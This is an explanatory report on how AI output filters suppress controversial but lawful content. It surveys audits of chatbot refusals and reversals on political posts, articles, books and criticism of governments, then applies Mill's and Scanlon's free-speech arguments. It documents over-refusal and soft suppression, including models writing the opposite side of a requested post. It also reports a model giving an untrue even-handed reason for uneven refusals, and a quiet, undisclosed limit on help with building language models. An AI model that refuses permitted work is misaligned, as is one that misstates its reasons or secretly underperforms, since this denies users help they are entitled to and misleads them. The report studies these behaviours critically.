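# Should AI Output Filters Suppress Controversial but Lawful Content?

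## What does an AI output filter do, and what counts as controversial but lawful?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from vast amounts of text and write replies a word or part of a word at a time. Without safeguards, a model can reproduce anything in its training text, including abuse and recipes for explosives. Developers therefore use output filters. An output filter is any means by which a developer stops or alters an AI system's answer because of its content. Some filters are trained into the model, and others are separate programs placed between the model and the user.

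Some of the content these filters block would help someone commit a crime, and few people object to blocking it. People disagree about blocking the rest, such as an essay on abortion or a rude poem about a head of state. Controversial but lawful content is material that is legal where the user asks for it, but that a developer withholds because it is divisive, offensive or disputed.

### One request, layer by layer

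A user might ask an AI model for a Facebook post arguing that women's competitions should exclude transgender athletes. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, included the question of transgender athletes among the 64 contested prompts they gave each of eight models. A developer can stop or change such a post at several points, some long before the user types anything.

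The earliest is the choice of training text. If a developer drops most opinion pages about sport and gender from the collection, the model will learn few of the arguments, and the post will be weak even though the model never refused to write it. Outsiders can rarely check for this. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues report that none of the eight companies disclosed its training data in a meaningful way. Someone other than the developer can also cause the gap. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that Western models avoid topics banned in China when the prompt is in Simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, but not when it is in Traditional Chinese. This is probably because censors had removed material from the mainland text before any AI company collected it.

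Models mostly learn to refuse in later training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. If the raters marked down posts about transgender athletes as hurtful, the model will tend to decline to write them, even though nobody wrote a rule against them. Developers also train models on written principles. OpenAI publishes its own, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes them as a target to train toward and test against.

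Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the example post should be allowed because the document permits political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic. A version built on slurs should be refused because the document bars language that demeans a protected group. So should a version that exploits the fears of young mothers, since content designed to manipulate the views of a particular person or demographic group is also barred. However, OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the document and that training sometimes generalises in unintended ways. Models also sample words with some randomness, so the same request may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

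The system prompt comes next. It contains the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives before the conversation starts. A developer can rewrite it without retraining the model. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes a real one, which instructs Claude to treat a request to argue for a political position as a request for the best case that the position's defenders would make, and to decline only for very extreme positions, such as endangering children. It also tells Claude to end with opposing perspectives or empirical disputes, so our user would get the post with these underneath.

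Classifiers are models, separate from the main one, that label a prompt or an answer as allowed or disallowed. A classifier can act on the request before the main model starts writing, or on the finished answer before the user sees it. What it blocks depends heavily on how sensitive the developer makes it. Google let programmers who used Gemini through its programming interface switch off most of the safety filters, but users of the app had no such control, so Noels and colleagues ran their prompts under both conditions. A classifier might wrongly flag the post about athletes simply because it mentions a minority. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) cites several audits in which moderation systems wrongly flagged identity-related content more often than other material.

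Products respond to flagged content in different ways. The user may get an error message or a stock apology. According to its system prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic may insert reminders, including an "ethics reminder", into the conversation when a classifier fires. Anthropic also runs automated checks on every request to Fable 5 and 5.1 and visibly passes some requests, such as those for hacking tools, to another model. These checks are meant to prevent physical or digital damage rather than political discomfort, but they still flag some harmless requests. In August 2026, Anthropic revised its biology classifier because it was catching everyday health questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related diversions fell by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing.

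The crudest layer compares the text with a list of blocked words and stops any match. Censors used such lists long before language models. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) note in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* that keyword filters often misclassify critical speech, such as activists' calls to action. Word matching can't distinguish a slur aimed at someone from the same slur quoted in a complaint about it. A list containing terms for gender identity would stop the example post and any rebuttal that used those terms.

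It is hard to tell from the outside which layer blocked a response. Noels and colleagues inferred that an external filter was responsible when they saw error messages or got identical wording in reply to many different prompts. They attributed the remaining refusals, which vary in phrasing, to training. These are sensible guesses, and the developers could settle the matter by publishing more.

### Refusal, soft suppression and over-refusal

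A refusal is a response that declines all or part of what the user asked for. Studies count refusals differently, which affects the refusal rates they report. Yadav and colleagues separate complete refusals from partial ones, in which the model distances itself from the request but still helps. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contradicted the request, as when a user asks for a post in favour of exclusion and gets one against it. They did not count answers that fulfilled the request and added counterarguments. By that rule, Claude's post with the opposing case underneath is not a refusal, though a stricter judge could disagree.

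Soft suppression means withholding content without refusing, through omission, evasion, hedging or added warnings. Noels and colleagues tested for omission by asking 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures, using the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the name. They recorded an omission when a model left out an accusation or achievement that enough of the other models mentioned. For example, a description of Joseph Stalin that left out the accusations of genocide would count. The method cannot detect omissions that all the models share, and it can count a brief answer as concealment. The researchers use the word "censorship" without requiring that anyone intended it.

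Hedging is easier to recognise. A model asked to write a business plan for a tobacco company might open with a list of ethical questions about tobacco. OpenAI gives this as an example of a violation of its rules.

Users can object to a refusal because they can see it, but they can't see soft suppression. In a June 2026 case, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to a passage in Anthropic's technical documentation for Fable 5. The company had limited the model's effectiveness on requests about building advanced language models, and the post's title suggests that users would not have known. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Anthropic made the intervention visible on June 11. The case shows that a developer can quietly lower the quality of help on a chosen subject, but it is not evidence that any developer has done so on political topics such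 as transgender athletes or reparations.

Over-refusal is declining a request that the developer's own rules would allow. Anthropic's similar description, refusing to respond to benign prompts, leaves open who decides what is benign. Judging refusals by the developer's own rules separates mistakes from policy. If one of OpenAI's models won't explain legal insider trading (company insiders may trade their own firm's shares under certain rules), that is a mistake by OpenAI's own standards, and engineers can fix it. If the model won't write a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, it is following the rule as written, and anyone who dislikes the result has to argue against the rule. Yadav and colleagues treat political censorship as a kind of over-refusal because the prompts are not harmful in themselves, but this makes a deliberate policy look like a mistake.

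### Harm and controversy

Blocking an answer on grounds of harm requires identifying an injury, a victim and how the answer could cause the injury. Bomb instructions easily meet this test because a reader could follow them and kill or maim people nearby, even if nobody can name those people in advance. Blocking an answer on grounds of controversy relies instead on offence, division or reputation.

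Developers act on both harm and controversy. Among the goals of its Model Spec, OpenAI lists preventing serious harm to users or others, and also protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm". Reputational harm falls on the company and consists of other people's anger at what its product wrote, so avoiding it is a controversy ground.

Yadav and colleagues draw a similar line by motive, separating safety from political filtering. Because motives are hard to observe, they replaced each sensitive prompt with a bland question asking whether the model could answer questions about the topic. They took a refusal of even that question as evidence that the topic, rather than any danger in the request, was the cause. Asking a developer to name the injury, the victim and the path has the advantage of not depending on motive, but a determined person can nearly always supply something ("division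 damages society, and everyone lives in society"). The distinction is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on how specific and how likely the injury is. It is clear in extreme cases but not in those between, as a few concrete requests show.

| Request | Injury, victim and path | Lawful? | Ground for blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps for building a remotely detonated bomb | All present | Varies with country and intent | Harm |
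| The volume of a spherical bomb one metre in radius | Present only if the user means to build it | Generally yes | Harm, or none at all |
| An article accusing a named neighbour of theft | Damage to the neighbour's good name | Depends largely on whether it is true | Harm, if false |
| An essay for or against reparations for slavery | None | Yes in the United States | Controversy |
| A post arguing that women's competitions should exclude transgender athletes | Disputed injury to a group's standing | Yes in the United States | Mainly controversy |
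| A satirical poem about a king | Offence | Yes in the United States; can be a crime in Thailand | Controversy |
| A post arguing that COVID-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory | Diffuse, through mistrust or hostility | Yes in the United States | Mainly controversy |
| A letter exploiting a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor | Clear target, arguable injury | Usually yes | Disputed |

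In one of OpenAI's own examples, a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb should get the formula and the number, but a user who wants help building the bomb, and asks for the volume in order to buy enough explosive, should get a refusal. The refusal can't prevent much, because the geometry is the same in both cases and any textbook contains it. OpenAI's stated reason is that helping someone who has announced an illicit aim would implicitly endorse that aim. This reason concerns what the answer would express rather than the harm it could cause, even though the case involves a bomb.

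The neighbour accused of theft is a hard case because it depends on whether the accusation is true. A false accusation directly harms the neighbour, while a true one may serve the public. The model usually can't tell which it is, so any rule will sometimes block a true accusation or allow a false one.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues distinguish between asking whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory and asking for a post arguing that it did. They think it reasonable for the system to answer the question with the most reliable information or the range of views, but they hold that refusing to write the post needs justification under human rights standards. A developer might answer that such posts encourage hostility toward people of Chinese descent. That harm is real, but the posts contribute to it only through many other people's choices, and the same could be true of a newspaper article on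 the subject.

The letter about the mayor is a harder case than it seems. OpenAI refuses to write it and offers an untargeted letter instead, citing its models' growing ability to persuade. Yet human canvassers routinely tailor their message to the listener. Whether the letter causes an injury depends on whether playing on a man's insecurities wrongs him even if he never notices, and people who agree about requests involving bombs disagree about that.

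### Lawful where, and blocked by whom?

Whether content is lawful depends on the country. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, but the United States does not. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues wrote their prompts to exclude illegal content and anything that could trigger legal liability, yet they included the question of whether Taiwan is a sovereign state. Noels and colleagues report that China requires generative AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", and a provider under that duty can hardly treat Taiwan's status as an open question. The prompts were lawful by the standards of the United States and countries like it.

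A company with users in many countries can apply the strictest law everywhere or vary its answers by location. OpenAI has chosen to vary them, but where local law requires it to leave out more than its own rules would, the model is supposed to tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why. If OpenAI follows this policy, users can at least distinguish omissions required by law from those the company chose.

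A company that declines to write a post is deciding what its product will do, and the user can try a competitor or write the post unaided. A narrow product, such as an airline's customer service bot, suppresses nothing important when it won't discuss reparations, which is why Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues tested only general-purpose systems. A state that forbids a post restricts every product in its territory and backs the ban with penalties. In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of free speech restrains the government, not private companies, so a complaint against a company has to rest on something else, such as its duties to users or its influence over what they can find out.

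In practice, company policy and government policy overlap. Dai and colleagues describe company moderation policies as products of law, politics, social norms and corporate values. A company that expects a new law may tighten its filter before any official asks it to. When a Chinese chatbot declines to discuss Taiwan, it follows both its developer's policy and its government's, and the user may see only a stock apology.

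## How often do chatbots decline lawful but controversial requests?

Researchers have reported that chatbots refuse anywhere from less than 0.1% to more than half of lawful but controversial requests. The range is due partly to differences between models, but more to what the researchers asked the models to do and whether they counted evasive answers as refusals.

### Taking a side

In August and September 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues gave eight models the same 64 prompts. Twenty-four asked what arguments people make for a position, and forty asked for a Facebook post promoting one. The subjects included whether Marine Le Pen's ban from the French presidential election threatens democracy, and whether Russia or Ukraine is to blame for their war. The table gives the share of prompts that each model fulfilled, with the overall score of the same company's model in a similar test in February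 2024.

| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All prompts | February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | not tested |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 100% | 93% | 95% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 80% | 80% | not tested |
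| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | not tested |

The six Western models supplied every argument requested, but only Grok 4 wrote every post. Claude Sonnet 4 refused about 17 of the 40 requests for posts. Its users could still find out what the other side thinks, but they lost help in saying it publicly, which matters little to a fluent writer and more to someone writing in a second language. Only the two Chinese models refused requests for arguments, always on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre or the treatment of Uyghurs.

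The order in the middle of the table is uncertain. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are only four prompts apart, and the researchers submitted each prompt once, in English, with no follow-up. They also chose the subjects through discussion among themselves, so a different team might have picked harder or easier ones. They tested 12 prompts per model to compare responses through the API with those in the ordinary chat window, and found no significant difference.

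Anthropic's and Google's scores roughly doubled in the eighteen months between the two tests, while several developers were trying to reduce refusals. The share of Facebook posts that Claude wrote rose from 0% in 2024 to 58%. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues added prompts between the tests, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain, but new prompts alone are unlikely to explain an increase that large.

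In a companion chapter, *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, Greene and Shapiro (2025), of Princeton University, selected subjects at random rather than by hand. They drew 50 headlines from 30 news sources popular in the United States, ranging from the *New York Times* to Infowars, and used AI models to turn them into 264 opinion questions. GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each had to answer every question "yes", answer it "no", and write a social media post for each side, for a total of 1,056 responses per model. GPT-4o then labelled which side each response took.

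None of the models Greene and Shapiro tested refused outright. But when asked for a post on the "no" side, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 wrote one for the "yes" side 22% of the time. They reversed 11% and 13% of the "yes" posts, respectively. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed at most 6% of either kind. In one case, GPT-4o was asked to argue that suspending a professor for online comments about Gaza would not infringe academic freedom, and it defended academic freedom instead. DeepSeek V3, asked for a post blaming China for supplying Iran with missile fuel materials, wrote that China adheres strictly to international law.

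Some reversals matter little. One question was whether event organisers should always put safety first, and few people need a post arguing that they shouldn't. Other reversals may be mistakes rather than policy, since the models had to base each post on an earlier answer and could have lost track of the requested side. Labelling errors probably explain only a small part. The labels matched human judgement 89% of the time, but the same procedure labelled 95% of GPT-4o's plain "no" answers as taking the requested side.

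GPT-4o refused 22% of the "no" posts if these reversals count as refusals, as they do under the rule used by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues. Greene and Shapiro put the reversals in a separate category, so under their rule GPT-4o refused none.

### Repeating an article, discussing a book

Dai and colleagues set models a much easier task. Their monitoring system, AI Watchman, sends a model the words "repeat after me" followed by the text of a Wikipedia article, and records whether the model repeats it. The 3,121 articles cover 421 topics, of which 401 came from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 from research on what censors block on the Chinese web. The researchers used Wikipedia because its neutral style gives a filter little to react to except the subject.

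In the summer of 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the articles and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek-V3 refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese translation. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that programmers can run on any text, flagged 2.4%. About four-fifths of its flags were for violence, including one on a biography of Joe Biden that mentions the car crash that killed his first wife and their daughter.

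The test asks a model to repeat an article the user has pasted in, so a refusal withholds no information from the user, but it can show whether a subject alone sets off a filter. In around 70% of its refusals, GPT-4.1 gave the text's length as the reason. Dai and colleagues doubt this explanation because GPT-4.1 refused "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", an unusually long article, on those grounds but repeated longer ones more than 380 times. They shortened the articles, tried again, and counted only the refusals that remained. If length did cause some of those, the 3.9% figure overstates how sensitive GPT-4.1 is to subjects.

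Because AI Watchman repeats its queries every two weeks, Dai and colleagues could also see changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. Each topic had only about ten articles, so this was a change of roughly four articles. News coverage of Gaza ceasefire talks had increased at the time, but GPT-5 showed no similar rise in refusals.

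In the week of 2 September, GPT-5 began refusing to repeat two articles it had previously repeated, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion rose a week later. Texas legislators had just passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who distribute abortion medication. To rule out chance, the researchers ran several prompts on GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated article. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that article in the regular rounds.

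The rise in abortion refusals was therefore probably real, but its cause is unknown. The only evidence for a link with Texas is the timing, and GPT-5's refusals referred to medical instructions and dosages, which are concerns about harm rather than controversy. The result for "Anti-abortion movements" also suggests that audits may be unreliable if they try each prompt only once.

Chatbots almost never refuse to answer questions about controversial books. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) matched 200 books that people had formally asked American schools or libraries to remove or restrict, including *Gender Queer* and *Beloved*, with 200 books of similar age and genre that had no recorded complaint. In February 2026 they put 17 questions about each book to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3,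 Qwen-Plus and Grok-4.1-Fast. Of the 40,800 answers, 30 (0.07%) were refusals.

The chatbots used cautionary language in 44.6% of answers about the challenged books and 33.3% of answers about other books. The gap was smallest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 8 percentage points, and largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 15. Yu and colleagues conclude that developers have moved from refusals to warnings, which would be a form of soft suppression.

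However, the evidence for suppression is weak. The researchers detected warnings by searching for phrases such as "mature content" and "explicit", and in one prompt they asked why the book had been challenged. An accurate answer about *Gender Queer* will almost certainly contain such words, and this prompt produced the widest gap, 19 points. A parent who asks whether a 14-year-old should read a book presumably also wants to know about its sexual content. Answers about the two groups of books were almost equally long, so the models do not seem to have given less information about the challenged ones.

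Yu and colleagues also argue that the models exaggerate the link between challenged books and sex, but their figures suggest that the models bring up sex too readily whatever the book. They estimate that about 65% of the challenged books contain sexual content, while 87.5% of the answers about those books mentioned it. About 5% of the other books contain sexual content, yet 44.5% of the answers about them mentioned it. The difference between the two groups is thus about 60 percentage points in the books but only 43 in the answers.

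### Criticising governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026, tested whether models refuse more often to criticize governments that punish criticism. The Board is a panel of experts that rules on what may appear on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds it through a trust that Meta does not control, and the study included a Meta model.

In March 2026 the Board sent ten models seven kinds of request, in English and from an Australian internet address. Two asked for criticism that a user could distribute, a protest flyer and a satirical poem. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether there were good reasons to protest, and two involved violence. The requests targeted four leaders or institutions in each of ten places. The Board classed Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey as restrictive because they actively enforce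 laws against criticising the authorities. It classed Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States as permissive. The Board made each request five times and, after some technical failures, collected 13,524 responses.

On average, the models refused 14% of the flyers and poems about permissive places and 34% of those about restrictive ones, but the pattern differed greatly between models.

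| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The Board tested GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick as well as Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini. GPT-5.2 refused often but almost evenly, so users critical of the King of Thailand were treated much the same as users critical of the King of England. Llama 4 Maverick refused less often overall, but its refusals protected some rulers and not others. Someone choosing between GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick would have to decide whether frequent or uneven refusals are worse, and a single refusal rate wouldn't help them decide.

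There was no such gap between restrictive and permissive places for the other requests. Models refused 41% of the opinion questions in both groups, and more than 90% of the requests involving violence. Nearly every model that refused anything refused flyers more often than poems, so the models seem to react to the prospect of political action as well as to criticism.

The models may have absorbed local laws, but their refusals match those laws only loosely. Some refusals did cite a law. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, declined to write a flyer against Thailand's king, citing lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch. But Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places even though it does not punish criticism of its leaders, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused most. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five flyers requested against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip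 Erdoğan, despite Turkish laws against such criticism. Perhaps the models learned to treat anything near a dispute with China as delicate, regardless of Taiwan's laws. The Board says it cannot determine the cause from outputs alone.

The models' explanations for their refusals are of little help, since some were plainly untrue. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of the five flyers against Erdoğan, and one refusal read, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." Yet it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, while refusing every flyer against the leaders of China and Saudi Arabia and the King of Thailand. A model produces its reason for a refusal the same way it produces any other text, so the reason may not describe what happened inside the model. Users who receive such a reply may still believe the model follows an even-handed rule.

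An ordinary user of a chat app might meet more or fewer refusals than the Board did, because the Board turned off the optional filters of the cloud services it used and told each model to follow the user's instructions exactly. The Claude models it tested were also not the newest, since Yu and colleagues had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 a month earlier. Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, that several AI companies did not immediately respond to the findings.

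### Models built under Chinese rules

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has legal reasons to refuse requests about subjects that are sensitive in China, and its models refuse them far more often than other models do. In the test with Wikipedia articles, DeepSeek-V3 refused 31% of those on the 20 topics censored on the Chinese web, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%. DeepSeek's refusals also varied little between rounds, with only seven English articles refused in some rounds but not others, compared with 173 for GPT-4.1. One would expect this consistency from a fixed filter outside the model, and many of the refusals were error codes with the message "Content Exists Risk".

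The 31% refusal rate is an undercount because Dai and colleagues excluded responses that substituted a different text without openly declining. For example, when asked to repeat a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek sometimes produced a different one, which called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China".

High refusal rates could reflect general caution rather than political censorship. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests this by changing only the setting of each request, from China to a foreign or invented country. If the models were merely cautious, they should refuse at similar rates in every setting, but the Chinese models refused substantially more when the setting was China.

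Liu and colleagues also drew on earlier research into Chinese social media, which found that censors often leave harsh criticism of the government online but delete posts that could mobilise people. The models similarly refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Unlike the censors, they also refused some requests for criticism that involved no organising. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because a developer may be punished for letting banned content through but loses little by blocking too much.

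They also found the China effect in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A restriction in such a model remains wherever someone runs it, including in countries where the content is lawful.

Two other studies support the view that the restrictions are narrow. In one, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus refused less than 0.3% of requests involving the challenged American books, many of which are about sex or race. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will assist influence campaigns, compared ordinary political requests with requests based on 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that its military violently suppressed the 1989 protests. For ten of the nineteen models, compliance was less than ten percentage points lower on the claims about China than on ordinary political requests. *InfoOps Bench* attributes part of the low compliance of two Chinese developers' models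 to political censorship rather than to safety training.

The Oversight Board found that Western models also refuse requests for flyers more often than requests for poems, and Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for flyers against Xi Jinping. Training text may be one cause. Tang also describes a May 2026 study in *Nature* in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It replied in English that China is generally not considered one, but in Chinese that the answer depends on how one defines democracy. The researchers think that government-influenced text in the training data affects such answers, but they found no evidence that any government had deliberately tried to influence chatbots.

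### What counts as a refusal

Much of the disagreement between the audits comes from the different tasks they set, because refusal rates vary widely even within one family of models. Versions of DeepSeek-V3 refused 0.3% of questions about challenged books, 2.5% of Wikipedia articles, 20% of the prompts from Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, and 35% of flyers and poems about restrictive governments. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the articles and 20% of the 64 prompts, and its successor GPT-5.2 refused just under a quarter of the flyers and poems. Refusals become more common as requests move from information towards persuasion and protest, so an average over all controversial requests would depend mainly on how many flyers the researchers included.

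Refusal rates also depend on what each study counts as a refusal. The Oversight Board included satirical poems that contained no criticism and opinion answers that gave both sides instead of the "yes" or "no" it had demanded. Its 41% refusal rate for opinions therefore includes balanced answers that many users would be happy with. In their study of political censorship, Yadav and colleagues counted only explicit refusals and excluded softer methods, such as selective framing, so their measure would miss a model that answered with a distorted account of history.

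Even when researchers agree on categories, they usually use another AI model to apply them at this scale. SpeechMap, a volunteer project that tests how models handle requests to write contentious speech, classifies each response as complete, evasive or a denial. When it replaced its judge model, GPT-4o, with the cheaper Grok-4.1-fast, it had the new judge relabel all 569,000 responses in its collection, which came from 269 models.

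About 31,000 labels changed under the new judge, most of them into or out of the evasive category. The overall share of complete responses barely moved, from 63.8% to 63.6%, but the shares for individual models moved much more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 35% to 29%, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 55% to 51%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus rose from 76% to 80%, though none of these models had changed its behaviour. xAI makes both the new judge and some of the project's top-scoring models, but SpeechMap publishes all its data so others can check the labels.

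Some responses have no correct label. SpeechMap found examples in which a model refuses to help and then provides what the user wanted. In comparisons between developers, large gaps are safer to trust than small ones, and counts of outright refusals are safer to trust than counts of evasions.

### Newer models

Even a well-measured rate can go out of date quickly, sometimes without a new model. Grok 4 Fast completed about 78% of SpeechMap's requests when it first appeared, well below the usual rate for xAI's models. After SpeechMap published the result, xAI changed the model's system prompt, and in a retest the model completed 94% of requests with step-by-step reasoning on and 98% with it off. The reasoning setting made a much larger difference for the later Grok 4.20, which completed 98% of requests with reasoning on and 63% with it off, the mode that gives faster answers.

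Figures for models released since mid-2026 are scarce. *InfoOps Bench*, from July, found that Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of requests critical of China and 70% of ordinary political requests. That suggests broad political caution with no special protection for China, unlike the pattern the Oversight Board found in Claude Sonnet 4. The two tests used different tasks, so they cannot show how much Anthropic's models have changed. These audits also do not show how well Claude Fable 5.1 follows its system prompt's instructions on political requests.

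## Do the classic arguments for free speech apply to an AI system's answers?

Philosophers developed the main arguments for free speech with governments and human speakers in mind. A chatbot's refusal doesn't fit those assumptions well. A company is withholding the words, and they are nobody's opinion, since the model would have written them only because a user asked. The arguments can still apply if they protect someone other than the speaker, such as listeners.

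How well the classic arguments apply depends largely on what the user asks for. On reparations for slavery in the United States, for example, a user can ask a model to explain a view ("What do supporters of reparations say?"), to argue for it ("Write a post calling for reparations"), or to state its own opinion ("Should the country pay them?"). The classic arguments support explaining most strongly. Their support for arguing is less consistent, and a couple of them count against a model offering opinions at all.

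### Truth and dead dogma

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), gave four grounds for letting people express any opinion. The last two belong together, which leaves three arguments:

1. The silenced opinion may be true. Anyone who denies this claims to be infallible, and nobody is.
2. An opinion that is false overall may still contain part of the truth. The prevailing opinion rarely contains all of it, and people find the remainder only when opinions collide.
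3. Even if the prevailing opinion is the whole truth, people who never hear anyone contest it will hold it as a prejudice. They forget the reasons for it and, in time, what it means. It becomes a "dead dogma".

Mill thought the evil of silencing an opinion lay in "robbing the human race", and that people who reject the opinion lose more than those who hold it. None of his premises depends on what speakers gain by speaking, so his argument doesn't fail just because the speaker is a machine.

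Mill also considered the objection that everyone has to act on fallible judgement. Governments levy taxes and fight wars without being certain they are right, so on this view they may also suppress opinions they judge false. Mill answered that presuming an opinion true because it has survived every challenge is very different from assuming it true in order to prevent a challenge. He used "infallibility" to mean deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the opposing case. According to The Victorian Web, an online resource on Victorian Britain, Mill is defending rational belief as well as true belief, because fallible people have no good grounds for confidence in a view that nobody may attack.

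Under Mill's argument, a developer can therefore train a model to say that vaccines don't cause autism, as long as the model will also explain what people who disagree believe and why. Mill wants dissenting views to be heard, and a model can present them without treating both sides as equally likely to be right.

Developers often withhold material because it is divisive rather than because they think it false. Some of Mill's contemporaries similarly defended certain beliefs as good for society whether or not they were true, and he replied that "the usefulness of an opinion is itself matter of opinion". People likewise disagree about whether an essay on reparations would be divisive, and whether that would be bad. Offence is no better a test, because in Mill's experience people take offence whenever an attack on their views is "telling and powerful". A filter that blocked whatever gave offence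 would therefore block some of the best arguments along with the crudest.

Mill's argument for free speech is hard to apply to chatbots because they have no convictions, or at least none of the kind he had in mind. In *On Liberty*, he insists that people hear opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them" and who defend them in earnest. He warns against getting them from one's own teachers with the refutations attached, which is close to what a cautious chatbot provides.

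But a few sentences later Mill says that where an important truth has no opponents, people must imagine some and supply them with the best case a devil's advocate could make. A devil's advocate doesn't have to believe the case he makes. Mill seems to have valued sincerity mainly because sincere people argue best for their view, so a machine that argues equally well gives readers most of what he wanted. It doesn't show them, as meeting a believer does, that a sensible person can hold the view.

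Mill wanted people to know a view in its "most plausible and persuasive form", so his argument supports giving users a one-sided essay, not just a neutral summary, when they want to understand the other side. The argument is weaker for a Facebook post, because a user who wants to publish one usually knows the case already, although some of the post's readers may not. It gives almost no support to a request for the model's own opinion, because a verdict without the reasoning doesn't help anyone understand the view.

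The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer objected in *Free Speech: A Philosophical Enquiry* (1982) that the argument from truth depends on free speech leading to knowledge, when false beliefs are often more attractive than true ones. Yudof replied in a review of the book, titled *In Search of a Free Speech Principle* (1984), that Schauer demanded strict proof of the benefits of speech while largely taking its harms for granted. But Yudof accepted Schauer's point that the argument is stronger where the truth is less certain. It therefore protects speech about ethics, politics and religion better than speech about settled science, and gives a developer little reason to have its model argue that the earth is flat. The worry about dead dogma still gives some reason to have the model explain what flat-earthers believe, since few people could say offhand how they know the earth is round.

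### Listeners who judge for themselves

Mill's arguments rest on the consequences of silencing people, while T. M. Scanlon's *A theory of freedom of expression* (1972) starts from the powers that citizens could accept a government having. An autonomous person, in Scanlon's sense, decides for herself what to believe and which reasons to act on, so she could not accept a government that protected her from false beliefs by controlling what she heard. Scanlon concluded that two kinds of harm can never justify a legal restriction on speech, which he called the Millian Principle. The first is that listeners came to believe something false, and the second is that they did something harmful because the speech convinced them it was worth doing.

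The principle rules out certain justifications for restricting speech rather than protecting certain acts. Lecture notes on it from MIT OpenCourseWare contrast persuading or enlightening people, which helps them see their reasons, with threatening them, paying them or giving them new means. Bomb instructions give people new means, so a government may ban them, while the case for reparations gives people reasons. The principle thus offers a philosophical basis for separating harm from controversy. The distinction is imperfect, because someone who advises bank robbers, an example from the notes, may be no less responsible than the driver of the getaway car.

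Since Scanlon was concerned with the autonomy of listeners, it makes little difference that the speaker is a machine. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues polemically that attacks on AI speech are attacks on the reader, because they assume he can't be trusted to weigh ideas for himself. Chatbot users also have unusual control over what they hear. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, writing about an earlier round of The Future of Free Speech's tests, note that people will seldom get hate speech or misinformation from a chatbot unless they ask for it, whereas social media users have much less control over their feeds.

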